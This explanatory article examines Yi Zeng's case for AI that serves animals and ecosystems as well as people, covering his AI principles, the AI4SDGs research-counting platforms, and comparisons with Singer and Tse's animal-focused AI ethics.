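# Yi Zeng on AI for sustainable development and the interests of non-human beings

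## Who Yi Zeng is and why he finds human-centred AI too narrow

Yi Zeng (曾毅) is a Chinese computer scientist who builds AI models inspired by the brain and writes about the ethics and governance of AI. He has led the drafting of several sets of AI principles in China and has advised UN bodies on the subject. Many institutions that publish such principles describe their aim as "human-centred" AI. Zeng thinks this aim is too narrow. He wants AI to serve animals and ecosystems as well as people, and he expects that some AI systems will one day count as living beings and share a society with other living beings.

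### Posts and institutions

Most biographies of Zeng call him a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research academy in Beijing. He still had a researcher's title there in January 2026, when the *People's Daily* published a discussion of superintelligence, *为何全球关注超级人工智能（连线评论员）* (彭 and 曾, 2026; 曾 is Zeng). By July, the news site Guancha was introducing him as Wu Yuzhang Chair Professor at the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, part of Renmin University of China, in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (观察者网, 2026). *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (邢, 2026) gave the same title in November. It is unclear whether he kept a post at the Academy.

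In July 2026 Zeng was also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which he founded, and in November he chaired the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, whose annual summit takes place in Wuzhen. He also founded the Center for Long-term AI, which leads the AI4SDGs Think Tank, an online repository of AI projects that help or harm the UN's development goals. An undated biography, Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, also lists him as director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which has published much of his work on principles.

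Zeng's UN roles are mostly memberships of expert groups. PhilPeople's *Yi Zeng* lists him as a member of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI and of two groups at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture: an ad hoc group on AI ethics, and a later one on implementing UNESCO's Recommendation on the subject. UNIDIR's *Yi Zeng* adds a non-resident fellowship at the UN's disarmament research institute. Some of these roles have probably ended, since UNESCO adopted the Recommendation in 2021 and the UN advisory body delivered its final report in September 2024, but biographies still list his memberships of the ad hoc group and the advisory body in the present tense. Zeng has also sat on China's national committee for AI governance, so his views on animals and ecosystems are those of someone closely involved in official discussions of AI.

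### The Sustainable Development Goals, and whose interests count

In 2015 the UN's member states adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) to meet by 2030. The goals cover poverty, hunger, health, schooling, clean energy, climate action, life below water and life on land, among other things. They are divided into 169 targets, of which 139 have enough data to show a trend. According to *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026), the world has met or is on track to meet 15 per cent of those 139 targets and is making moderate progress on another 21 per cent. Progress is marginal on 32 per cent and has stalled on 17 per cent, while 15 per cent have fallen below their 2015 baseline. In his foreword, UN Secretary-General António Guterres names AI among the technologies that could speed up progress.

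Zeng sees a diplomatic use for the Sustainable Development Goals. In *Global Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence is not a Zero-Sum Game* (2021), he called sustainable development an aim that humankind shares regardless of cultural or political differences. But the goals are a lopsided guide to what AI owes other species. One goal covers life below water, one covers life on land, one covers climate, and nearly all the rest concern people. None addresses the welfare of individual animals.

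An *anthropocentric* view treats human interests as the only ones that count, or as overriding all others. An *ecocentric* view gives weight to ecosystems and all living things for their own sake. In practice the two often support the same policies, because people also need fisheries and a stable climate. They differ over losses that no human would ever notice. For example, only an ecocentrist has a reason to save a beetle species that is of no use or interest to anyone.

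Concern for animal welfare is different again, because it is concern for the individual animal rather than the species or the habitat. Shooting invasive goats on an island may save its plants, but it harms the goats. Someone who objects to human-centred AI might have any of these concerns, and they would lead to different AI systems.

### Nature in the Beijing AI Principles

Zeng was the lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua and Peking Universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed them the same day. The principles are not law. TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019) pointed out that China's State Council neither wrote nor endorsed them, although the Ministry of Science and Technology backs the academy and very likely approved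 the text.

The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* sets the aim of "beneficial AI for mankind and nature" in its preamble. Three of the 15 principles also mention nature, ecology or the environment. Under "Do Good", AI should benefit the environment as well as all of humanity, and improve "the well-being of society and ecology". Under two of the governance principles, AI should remain beneficial to society and nature, and one of these addresses superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive function). At the launch, Zeng spoke of AI "beneficial to both humanity and nature", according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

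The phrase about the well-being of ecology is the most interesting of these. Someone who valued forests only for protecting people would have no need to speak of an ecology's well-being. But the next principle, "For Humanity", puts people first, stating that AI research should serve humanity and conform to human values and the overall interests of mankind. The drafters forbid using AI to harm human beings but include no such ban for any other creature, and they never mention animals. They also give no rule for conflicts between human and ecological interests, such as when an AI system helps a fleet catch more fish, which feeds a coastal town but strips a reef.

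TechNode complained that the principles did too little to address how AI is actually developed and used. The complaint applies especially to the passages on nature, because a developer who wanted to comply would not know what to measure. The fair reading is that in 2019 Zeng and his co-drafters named nature as a beneficiary alongside humanity and left open which comes first, though their wording favours humanity.

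A year later, Zeng described humans as part of nature, rather than listing nature as a second beneficiary alongside them. In April 2020, Gronlund (2020), in *Yi Zeng*, published Zeng's answers to questions about COVID-19 for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. Asked how humanity could become more resilient, Zeng answered that people are interconnected with the environment as well as with each other, and that "we are only a portion of the ecosystem".

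Ecocentrists rely on this picture of the world, but their ethics goes further. Zeng was arguing from prudence. He said that humanity is vulnerable and so should keep its connections to the environment positive and sustainable. A farmer who cares only about next year's harvest could agree. The remark shows that Zeng thought in terms of ecosystems well before his group wrote its principles on climate and biodiversity, but not that he already valued ecosystems for their own sake.

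### The 2020 range of visions

In November 2020, Zeng spoke at a closed online meeting of Europe's national ethics councils, which the European Commission and the German Ethics Council organised together (German Ethics Council, *26th NEC Forum*, 2020). In his slides, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, he drew a range from "Human Centric" to "Ecology/Cosmos Centric" and set out nine schools of thought about what AI is for.

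In his talk, Zeng listed nine approaches to AI and named backers for eight of them. He listed human-centred AI with Stanford University and Japan, trustworthy AI with the European Union's expert group, human-compatible AI with the University of California, Berkeley, and friendly AI with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. He also listed beneficial AI, responsible AI, AI for social good, and AI for sustainable development, where he placed his own Beijing principles. The ninth, listed without a backer, was "Harmonious AI", or "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis", and he spent most of the rest of the talk arguing for it.

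He did not claim that the other eight were mistaken. By his count, governments, companies and research bodies had put forward at least 76 sets of AI principles by the end of October 2020, and no set covered more than 70 per cent of the finer topics. He concluded that the proposals should complete each other instead of competing. This is a sensible argument against treating any one vision, including human-centred AI, as complete. But it does not show what is missing, since a set of principles could leave out 30 per cent of the topics and still cover ecosystems at length.

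The talk had very little on ecosystems. Zeng's examples were about people: a survey of 1,137 participants on privacy during the pandemic, a planning algorithm that pushed delivery riders to ride faster at the risk of their lives, and classroom cameras that read pupils' faces and emotions. The "symbiosis" in his title is between humans and AI. The same phrase, "Optimizing Symbiosis", had appeared in the Beijing principles in a passage about cooperation between disciplines, sectors and regions, so by 2020 he had widened it from human institutions to machines, but not yet to animals. He put "Ecology/Cosmos Centric" at the far end of a scale and left for later work the question of what an AI developer at that end would do differently.

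### Harmony, wa and Ubuntu

Zeng drew the idea of harmony from three traditions. He traced its root to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE and then extended it from the self, the family and governments to races and countries, and then to humans and AI. He explained *wa*, the Japanese word for harmony, as peaceful unity and conformity in a social group whose members put the continuation of the community before their personal interests. He summed up Ubuntu, an African philosophy, as "I am because we are". In his account, a person with Ubuntu belongs to a greater whole and is diminished when others are humiliated, tortured or oppressed.

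From all this he took a way for different parties to live together without one of them absorbing or ruling the others. He summed it up in the slogan "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which echoes a line of the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. In the 2021 essay, Zeng wrote that the West mostly sees AI as a tool, while Japan regards it as a companion and something close to a member of society. He thought a shared understanding of harmony could inspire coexistence between humans and AI.

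These ideas are much less obviously helpful to a pig. All three traditions, as Zeng presented them, chiefly concern relations among people. *Wa* fits animals worst, because an animal cannot put the community's survival before its own interests, and in a group that values giving way, the stronger members will find it convenient for the weakest to give way.

Confucian texts give mixed support for concern about animals. In one passage of the *Analects*, the stables burn down while Confucius is at court. He asks whether anyone was hurt but does not ask about the horses. Mencius, the most influential of his early followers, saw the seed of good government in a king who could not bear to watch an ox go to slaughter (the king had a sheep killed in its place). Mencius also held that concern should go first to kin, then to people in general, then to other creatures. Some eighteen centuries later,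 Wang Yangming went furthest, writing that a humane person forms one body with birds, beasts and plants. Zeng could have drawn on these texts in 2020 to make a Confucian case for animals that still ranked humans well above them, but he did not.

Ubuntu may have more to offer than he used. His explanation depends on what happens to "others", and people can certainly torture an animal. If "others" includes any being that can suffer, the idea extends easily to animals, but if it means only other persons, the tradition doesn't address animals.

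The best argument for including animals is that Zeng had already included AI, which is not human, so being human cannot be the condition for inclusion. Animals feel pain, depend on the same ecosystems as people and have always lived alongside them, so they seem to have a stronger claim than any machine had in 2020. A critic could answer that AI is included for reasons that don't apply to an animal such as a hen, because AI can converse and cooperate, and excluding it might one day be dangerous.

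The critic is right if harmony means a settlement among parties able to help or hurt each other, but if it means care for whatever belongs to the same whole, it includes the hen. Zeng's explanations fit either reading. The traditions therefore allow him to include animals but do not oblige anyone else to. He also needs the premise that what happens to an animal matters for the animal's sake.

### What human-centred AI leaves out

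The *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), from Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, says that the vision of human-centred AI needs refining as soon as possible. "Living AI" is Zeng's term for future AI that he would count as a form of life rather than a tool. The first reason the *Principles* gives for the change is that AI and brain science will very likely make it possible to create intelligent life that equals or exceeds human intelligence, and humans will then probably lose their place at the top of "the intelligence pyramid".

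This argument weakens the view that human interests come first because humans are the most intelligent beings, since that ranking could change. It does not refute other defences of human priority, such as the view that people owe special duties to their own species or that only beings who can take responsibility have full moral standing. The existence of a clever machine would not affect the first of these. Still, the argument explains why Zeng treats animals and future AI as parts of one problem, which he later develops into a view about how superintelligence might treat humans.

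Zeng still wants humans to control AI. At the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, as 观察者网 reported, he insisted that humans must be able to control all AI systems, and that AI should assist people as a tool and never take decisions for them. He therefore accepts human-centred AI in the sense that humans decide, at least for the systems that exist now, but rejects the idea that only human interests count. These positions are compatible, but together they leave animals and ecosystems dependent on what the people in charge choose to do with AI.

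## The platforms that track AI's effect on the Sustainable Development Goals

Zeng's group has tried to record what people are choosing to do with AI. It runs an online repository of AI projects, counts research papers on AI and the Sustainable Development Goals, and has built two tools for exploring links between species and between cultures. The counts give a rough idea of which goals AI researchers pay attention to, but they are much weaker evidence of AI's effect on poverty or wildlife.

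### The AI4SDGs Think Tank

Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI for Sustainable Development Goals (AI4SDGs) Think Tank* (2023), an entry in an online directory, describes the Think Tank as a repository that accepts both proposals and projects. By about 2025 it held more than 400 cases from 57 countries, with some for every goal. It was online by June 2023, when the directory added it, and the directory still marked it as active in April 2025, though that may mean only that the site was online, not that people were still adding to it.

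The AI4SDGs Cooperation Network and the AI4SDGs Research Program are related ventures, but neither is a database. The network, which Zeng leads according to Responsible AI UK, is for organisations that want to work together on the goals, and the program is for studies.

The platforms have good reason to record harmful uses of AI as well as helpful ones. *The potential of artificial intelligence for achieving healthy and sustainable societies* (2022) repeats a 2020 estimate that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 SDG targets and could hinder 59, which means that it could both help and hinder at least 24. The estimate is based on experts' judgement of what AI might do, not on measured effects, but it suggests that a list of successes would leave out many of AI's effects on the goals.

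Recording harms also makes the repository harder to compile. Suppose a farm uses AI to irrigate its fields, grows more food and drains a nearby wetland. Someone has to decide whether to file the project under hunger, water or life on land, and whether to call its effect good or bad. The answer may depend on whether the farmer or an ecologist submitted it. A total of 400 cases therefore means little without knowing who made these decisions and on what evidence. Some entries are also only proposals and have not yet affected anything.

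### Counting papers

In April 2024 Zeng presented a count of research papers to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The commission's *Report on the twenty-seventh session* (2024) describes a full day of discussion on data for development. UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body that serves as the commission's secretariat, lists Zeng's slides under that topic on 16 April.

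In *Capacity Building of Digitalization and AI for a Sustainable and Shared Future*, Zeng reported that 65,035 of 2,561,282 AI articles, or about 2.5 per cent, concerned the goals. For information and communication technology (ICT) as a whole, the figure was 215,803 of 10,273,641, or 2.1 per cent. If the ICT total includes the AI articles, as seems likely, just under 2 per cent of other ICT articles concerned the goals. AI articles would then be about 30 per cent more likely than other ICT articles to concern them.

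It is hard to say whether 2.5 per cent is low. Much AI research is on general methods, and a paper on recognising objects in photographs may later help conservationists count antelope even if it doesn't mention the goals. A count of papers that deal directly with the goals will miss such papers.

Zeng also compared the priorities of four countries with an average:

| Country | Most above average | Most below average |
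|---|---|---|
| United States | No poverty (+49%), decent work and growth (+34%), health (+32%) | Zero hunger (−46%), clean water (−30%), sustainable cities (−29%) |
| China | Life below water (+97%), clean water (+79%), clean energy (+51%) | Climate action (−33%), peace and institutions (−31%), zero hunger (−31%) |
| Germany | Industry and infrastructure (+77%), climate action (+32%), responsible consumption (+19%) | Zero hunger (−44%), clean water (−43%), life below water (−43%) |
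| United Kingdom | No poverty (+106%), climate action (+27%), clean energy (+20%) | Clean water (−48%), life below water (−43%), decent work and growth (−15%) |

These percentages appear to compare the share of a country's SDG papers that deal with a given goal with the average share for that goal. On that reading, if the average country devoted 2 per cent of its SDG papers to life below water, China would devote nearly 4 per cent. China can therefore have a low figure for climate action and still publish many papers on the climate. It would match the United Kingdom's number of climate papers if it published about 1.9 times as many SDG papers overall as the United Kingdom, and it probably publishes at least that many. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a scorecard for 14 countries, reports that China and the United States together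 contributed more than half of the papers in nearly all areas of AI research on the goals.

It is also unclear whether China's lead on life below water is good for fish. That goal covers fisheries and aquaculture as well as conservation, so papers on fattening farmed salmon and on protecting a reef could both count towards it. Someone who cares about ecosystems or individual animals would want to separate the two.

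### Three figures that do not make a trend

Zeng had given much lower figures before. In December 2020 he told a forum at Tsinghua University that only 0.1 per cent of more than 8 million papers on AI and computer science related to the goals, according to Pandaily's *UNDP Supports Tsinghua University in Organizing Global Dialogue on AI Cooperation*. Zhang (2022), in *Analyst seeks bigger role for AI in development*, reported a figure of about 1 per cent in June 2022. The 2024 figure of 2.5 per cent is 25 times the 2020 one, which might suggest that interest in the goals had grown that much in under four years.

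The 2020, 2022 and 2024 figures are not directly comparable. The 2020 figure covers AI and computer science together, the 2022 figure covers English-language papers on AI that bear "directly" on the goals, and the 2024 figure covers AI articles with no stated limit on language. None came with search terms or rules for deciding what counts as a paper on the goals, and Zeng called the 2020 work "initial studies".

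Most of the difference between the 2020 and 2024 figures probably comes from a change in how Zeng's team counted papers. The 2024 total closest to the 2020 one is the 10.3 million ICT articles. If the team had drawn both totals from the same field and counted them in the same way, the papers on the goals would have risen from about 8,000 to 215,803 while the whole field grew by at most 2.3 million papers. At least 9 per cent of the new papers would then have to concern the goals, about 90 times the earlier rate, which is hard to believe.

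The choice of method matters when counting SDG papers. *Agentic AI for Improving Precision in Identifying Contributions to Sustainable Development Goals* (2024) is about identifying such papers more precisely, and it cites earlier work on whether independent methods give the same results. Zeng's team also keeps adjusting its methods. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) extended the scorecard from 14 countries to 40 and refined the keywords for its analysis of papers on AI safety and governance. Such changes can improve a count but make it harder to compare with the previous one.

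The ranking of goals is better supported than the totals. In Zeng and Lu's scorecard, health, industry and education were the most popular research topics in all 14 countries. In 2022 Zeng had also named health and education as the goals AI supported most, and pointed out that both offer large financial rewards. He found little research on marine life, life on land or partnerships.

### From papers to effects

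A paper on detecting poachers can save elephants only if a ranger service adopts the system, keeps it working and uses it to catch people the rangers would otherwise have missed. Many systems described in papers are never adopted, and some of those that are will have no effect or a bad one.

The AGILE Index blurs this difference by using the numbers of SDG papers and reported SDG applications as one of the six dimensions of "governance effectiveness". A country can therefore raise its effectiveness score by publishing more papers, even if no one uses the results.

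Counting projects is a more direct way to track AI's real-world effect than counting papers, but the evidence on projects is often thin too. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Contributions to Sustainable Cities (SDG11)* (2022) examined AI projects in areas such as waste, air quality, transport and disaster response. It found that most had poor documentation of how they were evaluated, and that many were meant to serve citizens but didn't involve them. It recommended a standing call for projects and a simple template for developers to document the value of their work, both of which a repository like Zeng's could adopt.

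The University of Oxford has a smaller and stricter database. Its researchers surveyed projects between July 2018 and November 2020 and accepted 108. Each had to address at least one goal, use some actual form of AI, and have been in use in the field for at least six months, with documented positive impact and little or no evidence of side effects. These rules exclude the laboratory prototypes and proposals that can inflate a larger list. But the researchers accepted a website or a newspaper article as documentation, so readers can't use the database to judge how large a benefit was. Nor can they use it to judge how often AI does harm, which the Think Tank at least tries to record, because the researchers left out projects with known side effects.

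The Oxford researchers also found the most projects on health. Climate action came fourth, with 28 projects, and gender equality, peace and institutions, and partnerships came last, with fewer than five each. Since the Oxford researchers selected projects by hand and Zeng's team counted papers, their agreement on health is better evidence than either result alone.

ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also keeps a repository, which the Oxford researchers criticised for describing projects without analysing them systematically. ITU's *AI for Good Impact Report* (2024) presents uses of AI across all 17 goals. It also warns about lost jobs and pressure on the planet's resources, though a general warning is less useful than a record of which projects did harm and where. A research centre under UNESCO's auspices is more selective. GCED Clearinghouse (2021) announced the centre's call for nominations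 to a "Global Top 100" of AI projects, with a report on ten of the most compelling. A contest like this will turn up good ideas, but it won't record failures because people don't nominate them.

Another platform, LingXi, monitors progress on all 17 goals directly, using Earth observation and socioeconomic data. A Beijing research centre launched this set of AI models in September 2025 (AIRCAS, 2025). Satellite images can show that a forest has grown back, but attributing the regrowth to AI would require a comparison with similar forests where nobody used AI. Neither LingXi nor the repositories provide such comparisons, so how much AI has helped or hurt the goals overall remains largely unknown.

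### The Symbiosis Panorama and the Cultural Interactions Engine

Zeng's group also built the Symbiosis Panorama, an online map of links among humans, animals, plants and other living things. In his 2024 slides, Zeng wrote that all living beings are already closely connected but humans are not fully aware of it. He wants AI to show these connections and help protect them.

His example was ants. The entry gives a ratio of one human to a million ants and then describes how people eat them. Mexican cooks use the eggs of two species, people in parts of India, Burma and Thailand serve a paste of green weaver ants with curry, and people in North Queensland make an acidic drink from mashed ants. The entry ends with Auguste Forel, a psychiatrist who believed that ant societies were models for human society.

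The entry is remarkably human-centred for a tool about the interconnection of all life. It covers what people get out of ants, but not what ants do for soil and seeds or what people do to ants. Zeng may have picked the example for this reason. In a November 2025 lecture, he criticised AI models for answering questions about humans and ants with a list of uses for ants, according to Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025).

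The Panorama is a map of links, so it can't show whether an ecosystem is intact. Someone has to go and count what lives there. The Panorama is better understood as a teaching aid, although China Daily reported, when Zeng showed it in Hong Kong in April 2025, that its visual analysis confirmed "the integrity of ecosystems to a considerable extent".

The Cultural Interactions Engine does something similar for heritage. In 2024 it covered 897 cultural and 218 natural sites on UNESCO's World Heritage list. It places them on a similarity map and uses generative AI to describe the similarities and differences between two sites. Zeng's example compares the Peking Man site at Zhoukoudian with the fossil hominid sites of South Africa. The generated text correctly lists their insights into human evolution as a similarity and their locations and species as differences, though most visitors could have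 guessed this from the names.

ITU's case collection *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* includes Culturalink, a platform that appears to be the same project or its successor and is meant to take in data from at least 172 countries. The entry lists "directly protects cultural/heritage sites" among the platform's benefits, then describes digital copies and greater awareness. Those are worthwhile, but they don't physically protect the sites. A repository that accepts developers' descriptions of their own work will collect many claims like this one.

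### The case for balance among the goals

Zeng uses this evidence mainly to argue that AI should serve the neglected goals too. In 2022 he said it is vital to use AI on the 17 goals because they are complex and highly interconnected. He complained that most developers of enabling technologies ignore their connection to the goals. He also thought the AI community had done too little about the climate, and suggested using AI to monitor plants and animals and study how they interact with people.

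At a summit in April 2025, Zeng called for "balanced achievement" of the goals. According to China Daily, he said that biodiversity and cultural heritage lag behind hunger and health. He proposed that governments lead on long-term and public-welfare goals while companies pursue those that bring quicker returns. He also presented a World Internet Conference report that, according to China Daily, warned of an "intelligence divide" between countries and called for affordable ways to build AI capacity in poorer ones.

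The division of labour makes sense. Hospitals and schools buy software, so companies left to themselves will mostly work on health and education rather than on protecting animals. Hunger fits this pattern less well, at least in research, since three of the four countries in Zeng's slides gave it low priority.

The argument that AI projects should be balanced across the goals because the goals are connected is weaker. It might be best to concentrate on whichever goal does most for the others, and progress on one goal can also harm another, as with the farm that drains a wetland. AI also suits some goals better than others. The Oxford researchers thought this probably explained much of the uneven spread in their database, since gender equality and strong institutions may be harder to turn into problems that a computer can solve. If so, spreading AI projects evenly would waste effort that could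 do more good elsewhere.

Zeng could answer that biodiversity is different because AI is well suited to identifying species in images and sound recordings, and such work is scarce mainly because nobody pays for it. That is a good argument for public funding, but it doesn't assume that all 17 goals deserve equal progress, and it would hold even if AI turned out to be a poor tool for some of them. Equal progress would also do little for individual animals, whose welfare none of the goals covers.

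## Principles for AI that affects the climate, animals and ecosystems

In 2022, Zeng's group included animal welfare, which the Sustainable Development Goals leave out, in a set of AI principles. His International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published two documents on AI and the natural world that year. The *Principles on AI for Climate Action* came out in April. Zeng was its lead author, according to *What they say about Principles on AI for Climate Actions*, a collection of partners' statements. The *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation* followed on 25 August and went much further towards valuing other living things for their own sake.

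### The climate principles and AI's own electricity

The first climate principle, "For human and ecology good", is that AI should contribute to human development and to the "symbiosis of humankind, ecological systems and the environment".

Their practical recommendations mostly concern people. They suggest using AI to warn of climate disasters, run electricity grids, sort rubbish and support carbon trading. They also want AI to help protect forests, peatlands and oceans, but they describe these as ecosystems that absorb and store carbon. Valuing ecosystems only for their carbon would give no reason to protect those that store none.

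The principles also address AI's own harm to the climate. They call on developers to cut AI's energy consumption "as much as possible while meeting specific needs". Developers can use simpler models where the loss of performance is acceptable, improve training methods, design software and hardware together, and cool their servers with less energy. The principles encourage developers to use green power "where appropriate" and to train and run AI where electricity is relatively cheap.

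The advice about cheap electricity is odd in a document about the climate, because cheap power can come from coal. It may reflect China's plan to move computing to its western provinces, which have plenty of wind and sun, but the document doesn't make clean power a condition.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes figures relevant to this clause. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, or around 3 per cent of world demand. Data centres also do a great deal of work unrelated to AI, but AI is driving much of the growth. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' demand rose by 17 per cent that year, while electricity demand as a whole rose by 3 per cent. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose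 by 50 per cent, according to the trade outlet Enlit.

Over the same period, AI was becoming far more efficient. Enlit also reports that the energy needed per AI task has recently been falling by at least a factor of ten each year. If every task took a tenth of the energy and total energy use still rose by half, people would be running 15 times as many tasks. In practice, they are also moving to tasks that need more energy. Developers could therefore follow the energy clause on every task while total energy use doubled.

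Data centres' emissions will probably grow a little more slowly than their electricity use. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports this forecast from the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*. If it is right, their electricity will get somewhat cleaner, but not fast enough to offset the growth in use.

A possible defense of the clause is that AI may save more emissions than it causes, by improving grids or industrial processes, so a fixed limit on its electricity use could backfire. This is a decent argument against a limit, but it also supports making developers publish what their systems consume and save, which the climate principles do not require.

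### What the biodiversity principles ask for

The biodiversity principles call for AI development to move away from anthropocentrism "towards a more ecocentric approach". The Beijing principles, which Zeng had also helped draft three years earlier, said that AI should serve humanity and conform to human values. The biodiversity principles describe people and all other organisms as "common inhabitants of this planet" and say AI should help secure enough habitat for all of them.

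The drafters list several harms to avoid, including destroying wildlife habitats, changing the climate through "excessive energy consumption", and endangering species with industrial waste. They add that AI's negative impacts on biodiversity "should be carefully assessed and published". This is the most useful clause in either document, because an outsider can check whether a company has published anything. However, the drafters do not say who should assess the impacts, or whether a company that trains a chatbot must include the effects of using river water to cool its servers and of mining the materials for its chips.

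The principles call for AI to monitor animals and support "scientific intervention" for their welfare. They list promoting animal welfare as an aim in itself, and call on legislatures to watch for and regulate AI that harms it. They also state that living organisms should not undergo "unnecessary suffering" when people use ecosystem services, which are the things people get from nature, such as fish and timber.

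The drafters assume in that last clause that people will go on using other species. They make this explicit elsewhere by asking AI to promote the "humane sustainable development of biodiversity resources" along with research into alternatives. A fishery could satisfy this if it kept its stocks healthy and killed its fish quickly. The principles offer little support for the view that it is wrong to treat a fish as a resource at all.

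The principles are ecocentric, but they leave all authority with people. They require precaution, tests of accuracy and robustness, and "meaningful human control" for AI used in conservation. They also make humans responsible for any damage AI does to biodiversity.

### Three reasons for concern, and a cull that divides them

The drafters give three reasons for caring about other species. The first is that the life of every living being deserves respect, as human life does. The second is the health of ecosystems, in which each organism should have its "complete ecological functions". The third is that humanity's survival and development depend on biodiversity.

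These reasons often support the same action, and appealing to all three can attract more partners than appealing to only one. The drafters don't rank them. They come closest when they single out some endangered organisms for particular protection because they have ecological, scientific or social value, or "close emotional connections with humans". These criteria favour the panda over an obscure beetle, which is surprising in an ecocentric text.

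The reasons for protecting animals and for protecting ecosystems conflict when people cull an invasive species. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Coghlan, Parker and Lederman, 2026) describes traps that use AI to identify an animal's species and deliver a lethal bait. According to the paper, the poison often causes extreme suffering, and a trap that misidentifies a protected animal can kill it.

Suppose rangers put such traps in a New Zealand forest to kill brushtail possums. The possums, which people brought from Australia, damage native trees and eat the eggs and chicks of native birds. Concern for the ecosystem is a reason to kill them, but respect for each living being is a reason not to, since a possum can suffer as much as any native animal and did not choose to live there. Human interests also conflict, because tourists come to see the birds and trappers sell possum fur.

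Under the biodiversity principles, rangers running this cull would have to test the trap's accuracy, and even high accuracy might not be enough. If 100 possums and 900 native animals visit the traps, and the system identifies both correctly 99 per cent of the time, it will poison 99 possums and 9 native animals. About one in twelve of the animals killed would be one the cull was meant to protect. The rangers would also have to publish the harm and answer for it. If two poisons worked equally well, the rangers couldn't use the slower and more painful one, because the principles ban unnecessary suffering.

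It is much less clear whether the rangers should cull possums at all. The drafters never mention invasive species, and their wish for sufficient habitat for "all living organisms", read literally, includes possums. They ask people to avoid unnecessary harm, but the killing is necessary only if saving the forest matters more than the possums' lives, which is the point in dispute. Perhaps the rangers could use fertility control instead, but it would cost more, and more chicks would die in the meantime. The drafters also don't say how many chicks would have to be saved to justify poisoning a possum.

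"Meaningful human control" is also open to interpretation. It might require a ranger to approve each release of poison, or only to choose the target species and switch the trap on. Read as a whole, the document probably allows the cull, since its purpose is conservation and it forbids only unnecessary harm. But a ranger could comply with every clause without explaining why protecting the forest justifies killing possums.

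### Singer and Tse on the suffering of individuals

In their July 2023 slides, *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, the philosopher Peter Singer, best known for *Animal Liberation*, and the researcher Tse Yip Fai argue that if animals matter morally and AI affects them, AI ethics should take them into account. Their main reason for thinking that animals matter is that individual animals can suffer, though they add that other ethical theories and religious traditions also support this conclusion.

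On this view, a forest matters only because of the creatures in it that can feel. The pain of possums and of the chicks they eat matters, but a native tree has no value in itself. Singer and Tse don't rule out killing by drone, but they raise the conflict between human and animal interests, the risk of hitting the wrong target, and the difference between more and less humane methods. Their approach has an advantage over Zeng's here because it gives the ranger one thing to compare, but it offers no reason to save a rare plant that no sentient creature needs.

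Singer and Tse differ from Zeng most over factory farming, which neither of his 2022 documents mentions. They grant that AI may help farmed animals at first, by detecting disease and injury early and by removing human cruelty. But they expect better disease control to let farmers pack animals more tightly, and cheaper meat to then increase the number of animals on farms. They say this has happened before, when antimicrobial drugs made intensive farming easier. They conclude that AI in factory farms will probably increase total suffering, and that researchers should use AI to develop plant-based and cultivated meat.

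Nobody yet has the numbers to tell whether they are right. If AI made each hen's life a fifth less bad, a farmer would have to keep a quarter more hens to cancel the gain. If crowding made each life worse, any increase in numbers would add to the harm. Strict legal limits on crowding could also stop the process they describe. Coghlan and colleagues are more cautious. They think monitoring could improve welfare if someone acts on the results, though commercial pressure could push farms the other way. Still, because farmers compete on price, the antimicrobial precedent is a good reason to doubt that healthier animals will be happier.

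Zeng's drafters come closest to discussing farming in the climate principles, where they suggest using AI to "optimize breeds" and farming methods so that livestock produce less methane. This could easily make the animals' lives worse. A breed that reaches slaughter weight sooner emits methane for less time, but fast growth can also make animals lame. Singer and Tse would judge a new breed by how its members feel, which Zeng's climate principles don't address. The biodiversity principles' "alternative solutions" might include plant-based meat, although in context the phrase more naturally means substitutes for products taken from wild species.

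According to the slides, Singer and Tse reviewed 72 statements of AI ethics principles and found that only one, from the government of Serbia, discussed animals. None of 77 university courses did, and only seven of more than 200 papers and books did.

Zeng's biodiversity principles were almost certainly not among the 72 statements. Singer and Tse's slides do not list the statements, but they would surely have counted a document that mentions animal welfare three times as discussing animals. The principles also came out too late for their first review. Tse, posting as Fai (2022), announced the paper containing that review in *Peter Singer's first published piece on AI* on 15 July 2022, almost six weeks before Zeng's text appeared. Singer and Tse later updated the sample, since it includes Serbia's guidelines from March 2023. They may have missed Zeng's text, or left it out as a specialised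 document on conservation.

The count also depends on what "discussed" means. Coghlan and colleagues found that the European Commission's 2019 guidelines include risks to animals among the issues for developers to consider, and that the Montréal Declaration's first principle covers "all sentient beings". Singer and Tse either did not review these well-known texts or required more than a passing mention. Their broader point still holds, since Coghlan and colleagues also conclude that only a tiny number of guidelines consider how AI might affect animals.

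### Biospheric AI

In *Biospheric AI*, Korecki (2024) wants AI to protect the biosphere, which he defines as all life on Earth, understood as interdependent. He rejects human-centred and sentience-based ethics as too narrow. For him, harming the biosphere means breaking its cycles, or destroying living systems on such a scale that they cannot regenerate. Death in itself does not harm the biosphere, since predators and parasites are part of those cycles.

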